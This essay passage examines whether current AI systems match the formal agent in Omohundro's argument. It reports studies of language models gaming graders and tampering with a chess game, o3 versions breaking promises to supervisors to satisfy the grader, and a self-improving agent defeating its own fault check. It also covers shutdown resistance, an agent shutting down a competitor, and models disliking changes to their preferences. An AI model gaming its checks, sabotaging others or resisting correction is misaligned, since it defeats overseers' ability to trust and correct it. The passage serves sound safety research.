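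LeCun proposes guardrails built into the machine's planning. In his 2022 design, the machine uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible plans, then chooses the plan that scores lowest on a cost function. Part of that function is fixed, and learning can't change it. In a kitchen robot, for example, the fixed part might include a cost for swinging a knife near a person. The robot would check every plan against this cost, unlike a language model that has only learned to refuse. But the guardrail works only if the world model predicts that the knife will come near someone. A planner that searches very hard for low-cost plans will also tend to find those whose danger its model fails to predict. The approach remains a research programme, and LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on learned world models.

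Of the three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the verifier is the furthest developed, at least for software. But verification has been slow: experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. AI can now write very long machine-checkable proofs, so it could take over much of this work.

Proofs about software often concern narrow, exact properties. A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but the program could still calculate the wrong answer. Software is also unusually easy to capture in a world model, because a program's behavior follows almost entirely from its code and the design of the chip.

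### What a proof covers

A warehouse robot shows what changes when the constraint concerns the physical world. The designers want nobody to get hurt, so they write the specification "the robot never drives into a person" and program the robot to brake fully when it detects somebody within one metre. The robot travels at 2 metres per second and, on the dry floor assumed in its world model, stops in about 0.4 metres. The designers prove that it will never drive into anyone it detects one metre away, and a proof checker confirms the proof.

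Then someone spills water in an aisle. The robot needs about 2 metres to stop on the wet floor, so it hits a worker even though it brakes exactly as the program requires. The proof contains no error, but the world model did not include wet floors. If the robot's goal counts only the parcels it delivers, it also has a reason to prefer wet aisles, because braking slows it down less there. Omohundro warns about this kind of constraint.

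The specification can fail on a dry floor as well. The robot may stop half a metre from a worker so suddenly that a heavy box slides off the top and lands on her. The robot has not driven into anybody, so it has met the specification. The designers could add wet floors to the model and falling boxes to the specification, but they can't learn from a proof what else they have forgotten.

Omohundro notes that engineers can prove at most that a physical machine is very unlikely to fail, because a cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory. They can reduce this risk with redundancy. For example, the Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results.

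It is much less clear whether anyone could write a specification of harm in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as apparently impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, and compares the problem to writing laws without loopholes. Social harms are especially difficult to specify. To prove that an AI never manipulates anyone, for example, engineers would need a mathematical definition that separates manipulation from honest persuasion, and a model of how people respond to each.

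Defenders of proof can reply that a useful specification doesn't have to define harm. For example, a laboratory can require a machine that makes DNA to make only sequences that an authorised biologist has approved, and engineers can prove that the machine checks the approval. The biologist still has to judge whether each sequence is safe, but the AI can't bypass that judgement by controlling the machine. This reply works well for equipment with a narrow purpose, but less well for an agent that gives advice, runs a company or negotiates with people, because almost anything such an agent does could be harmful in some circumstances. Omohundro also expects good constraints to be hard to define for systems that operate freely in the world, and thinks people will probably need intelligent systems to help define them.

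Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm instead of proving that there is none. They would train a "Scientist AI" to explain the world and answer questions about it, without giving it goals. Before another AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. In the warehouse, it might recognise the danger of a wet floor even though no designer had listed it.

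The designers would no longer need a complete definition of harm, but they would have to trust the Scientist AI's understanding of it. They would also have to choose how much risk to allow, which raises the earlier difficulties with fixed limits. If the AI behind the guardrail had a goal that favoured harmful actions, it would have a reason to look for the ones whose risk the Scientist AI underestimated. Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI's estimates to become more accurate as it gets more computing power, but the AI it guards against may be getting more too.

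## How closely current AI systems resemble the agent in the argument

Nobody has built the formal agent. The most capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then, through reinforcement learning, to complete tasks. Their code contains no utility function or list of premises. In Loosemore's terms, they are closer to swarm relaxation than to canonical logical AI, because each choice comes from billions of numerical weights acting together. But a system can behave like a formal agent without being designed as one, so researchers have tested how the models behave.

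### Whether their choices fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers.

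A model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, so the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. A formal agent would choose x every time.

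The fit improved as models grew. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference loop like the one around San Francisco Bay, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models also valued gambles more consistently. For example, they came closer to placing a 50% chance of $100 halfway between $100 and nothing on their own utility scale. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

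These results support part of premise 1, since more capable systems look more like expected-utility maximisers. They don't support Omohundro's explanation, in which agents find and remove their own irrationalities, because none of these models rewrote itself. Their consistency increased as developers made them larger and trained them on more text.

The method also hides some departures from rationality. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap, so the experiment provides little evidence about completeness, the most disputed of the axioms. To find a gap, the researchers would have had to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers changed, as with the extra dollar on the Fabergé egg. Instead, they measured how confidently the models chose. Combining the answers from both orders of the options causes a similar problem. If a model always picks the first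 option, its answers split evenly and the researchers record indifference, although the model is responding to that order.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the cultural preferences models express in surveys are unstable when the format of the questions changes. A utility function fitted to averages over several formats can therefore predict the average well but still predict poorly what a model will do given one particular wording.

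One of Mazeika and colleagues' own findings counts against exact rationality. They offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and such a curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. If a model divides the value of money t months away by 1 + 0.2t, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in three months, which is worth only about $812 to it. But if both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $294 and $325, so it prefers to wait. A trader could charge it a dollar to exchange the earlier payment for the later one, and another dollar to change back when the earlier date arrived. This would work only if the model applied the same curve afresh on each date, which the experiment didn't test. Still, people discount in a similar way, and a model that learns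 from human writing may pick up human irrationalities.

### Mistakes in what training rewards

The chess robot's specification is a written sentence. A language model has written instructions too, but its behavior also depends on what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automatic *grader*, for instance one that runs tests on the model's code, so a mistaken constraint can be in the grader.

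*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) describes a chess experiment very similar to Omohundro's example. The researchers gave language models access to a computer and told them to beat Stockfish, a far stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before acting, sometimes tried to alter the game instead of playing it. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The instruction left out the rule, which people take for granted, that a player must win without tampering with the game. The experiment supports premise 2, but the task was almost impossible and the setup made cheating easy.

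It does not show why the models cheated. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward hacking* from *reward-seeking*. Reward hacking is getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the AI had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it leaves the tests alone only because it expects the grader to catch any tampering.

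Researchers can't identify a reward-seeking model from its behaviour alone when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

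They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often stated the conflict in its written reasoning and sided with the grader anyway. This is directly relevant to premise 3 because the model's understanding of what its developers wanted had little effect on what it did.

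The same tendency appeared even in trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more often with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties who weren't grading, choices changed much less from version to version. A separate test used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

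These were unfinished models, and the result may not hold for others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers, though one attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

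There is also evidence that a model can learn to cheat in one kind of situation without misbehaving in others. Scott Alexander's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks. But it refused, as the ordinary model did, to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader easy to see.

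The formal agent has one utility function for every situation. A theorist could write such a function for Hacker Opus by making the value of each act depend on whether somebody is grading it, but the function would only restate the observations. It seems more natural to describe the model as having different habits in different settings. Similarly, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says that having motivations, in its theory of how training selects them, doesn't imply having a coherent long-term goal. A motivation can be as small as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

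Developers have reduced cheating in released models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, and models from several other companies had rates above 10%. Gray Swan notes that even low rates add up because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent would take about four of every 100 opportunities. That is a problem for its users, but a machine that exploited every mistake in its specification would take all 100.

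### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a habit that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the process follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training increases the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, then

change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

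where Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader. Those answers succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%, with a reward of 1 for success. The average reward is 0.63, and the covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.027. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives the change in the trait's share after one round, a rise of about 4 points to 14%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 87% after ten rounds, even though the grader never checks for this reasoning. Soubki and colleagues measured traits in language models during training and found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes.

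In practice, the success rates would change, because a model also gets better at the tasks themselves. *Physics of RL* includes this in its toy model, where an AI can earn reward either with skills specific to one task or by working out what the grader rewards, and it improves at whichever it practises. With a single task, the task-specific skill may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

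Varied training can favor learning to work out what the grader rewards over learning the skills specific to each task. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 100,000 attempts. If they spend them all on one task, the skill specific to that task gets up to 100,000 attempts of practice. If they divide them evenly among 1,000 unrelated tasks, each specific skill gets at most 100. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 1,000 tasks, so it can still benefit from all 100,000 attempts. In the toy model, the rarer the tendency to seek reward is at the start, the more varied training must be before that tendency becomes dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting point.

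Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, puts such arguments into a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

The prediction about reward-seeking depends on assumptions that could fail. The toy model assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking.

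A habit of doing what the user intends is as general as reward-seeking. If graders reward the intended behaviour in 98 types of task out of 100, both habits could score equally well in those 98. Reward-seeking would score higher only in the other two, where the grader is wrong. Better graders would therefore remove much of its advantage. They wouldn't necessarily remove reward-seeking from a model that already had it, because training can't penalise it when both kinds of model behave the same way, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

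### Self-improvement by testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each change on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof for each one. The agent keeps an archive of past versions, not only the best ones, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one later. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

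In one run, the researchers tried to use this process to fix a fault in the agent. One version of the agent scored higher on the check for the fault by interfering with the check, but still had the fault. Requiring a proof that the fault was gone would have prevented this, provided the specification described the fault correctly. Because the process judges versions by their test scores, it can favour a version that defeats the test.

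Unlike Omohundro's self-improving agent, the system changes the program around a language model, such as its tools and the order in which it works, but not the model itself. It also uses a benchmark, rather than the agent's own goal, to determine whether a new version counts as better, so the agent isn't making the judgement that leads a realistic agent to preserve its goal. An agent can score higher in programming without having consistent preferences, so this kind of self-improvement offers little support for premise 1.

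AI has a larger effect on AI progress through ordinary research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports on an investigation at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, though Anthropic removed that analysis from the published version.

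Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a policy critic, cites a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. This isn't yet self-improvement in the strict sense, but the distinction matters less as AI does more of the work. A model that designs the training tasks and graders for its successor could affect the next model's goal, through a mistake or a preference of its own, without editing its own code.

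### Signs of the basic drives

Several groups have reported language models resisting shutdown in artificial tests, and Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such results to the pursuit of an assigned goal rather than a survival instinct. Omohundro explains self-preservation the same way, but his chess robot would resist being unplugged however clear the instructions were. Models that comply once the request is clear, by contrast, are giving weight to what people want.

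Evidence from stated preferences is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 short scenarios in which each of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. Larger models valued the starting points more closely in line with their likely endings, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. An agent needs this ability to have any instrumental goals, but having it doesn't mean the agent will want power. Most larger models disliked outcomes that would give an AI power through force. They moderately liked other kinds of power, but this liking did not grow with model size.

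AI agents can behave worse under pressure. The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes an experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. Anthropic had designed the setting to bring out dangerous tendencies, so the result shows that the model can work out this way of reaching its goal, but not how often it would use it in ordinary work.

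Models can behave better or worse in tests than in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better to pass it. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so tests remain useful for comparing models even when the rates they measure are unreliable.

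In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the Earth into computers. Outside the laboratory tests, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without seizing anyone's resources. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. So a machine can be capable of proving the hypothesis without behaving like the one in the thought experiment.

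This is very weak evidence about Minsky's case, because there is no reason to think that Claude chose its actions by maximising the probability of a proof. Even if it had, it might have left other people's computers alone. Suppose it had a 90% chance of success with the computers it was given. Taking others would raise this to 95% if nobody stopped the project, but there would be a 20% chance that somebody noticed and did so. The chance of a proof would then be 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, so a pure maximiser would keep to its own computers. It would take others only if it became much better at avoiding detection, or if the problem were much harder to solve with the computers it had.

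### Whether current models protect their goals

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models mind having their preferences changed. If a model preferred outcome x to outcome y, they described a future in which it would prefer y to x, and measured how much it valued that future. Larger models tended to dislike these reversals more, especially when the original preference was strong, as premise 5 predicts. But the researchers caution that this result doesn't show models resisting changes in practice.

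Developers can still change models a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues retrained one to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered. Small amounts of training can also do damage. Alexander describes a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, after which it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and praising Hitler. A formal agent with control over its own program would have refused that training, as Omohundro's book-loving agent refuses to become an arsonist. Current models lack that control, and training can easily change their goals, so far as they have any.

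A mistake can still survive training even if the model does nothing to protect it. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises, and keep breaking them wherever it predicts that no grader will object. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could do well in both alignment training and alignment tests.

They also distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants something else and seeks reward so that training doesn't change its real goal. The second model would be doing what premise 5 describes, though by hiding its goal rather than openly resisting as the chess robot would. The experiment on o3 can't show which kind of model o3 is, since both would follow the grader while being graded.

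### Limited capabilities

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that assessment in October 2026, and its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and the success of its alignment training. METR also thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment.

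METR's reasoning fits the experiments. A late version of o3 that breaks a promise to finish a program has the fault described in premise 3, but its developers can read its reasoning, stop it and retrain it. The machine described in premises 4 and 5 could prevent them from doing so, which requires abilities that METR judged Anthropic's models to lack. Given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, its models may not lack these abilities for long.
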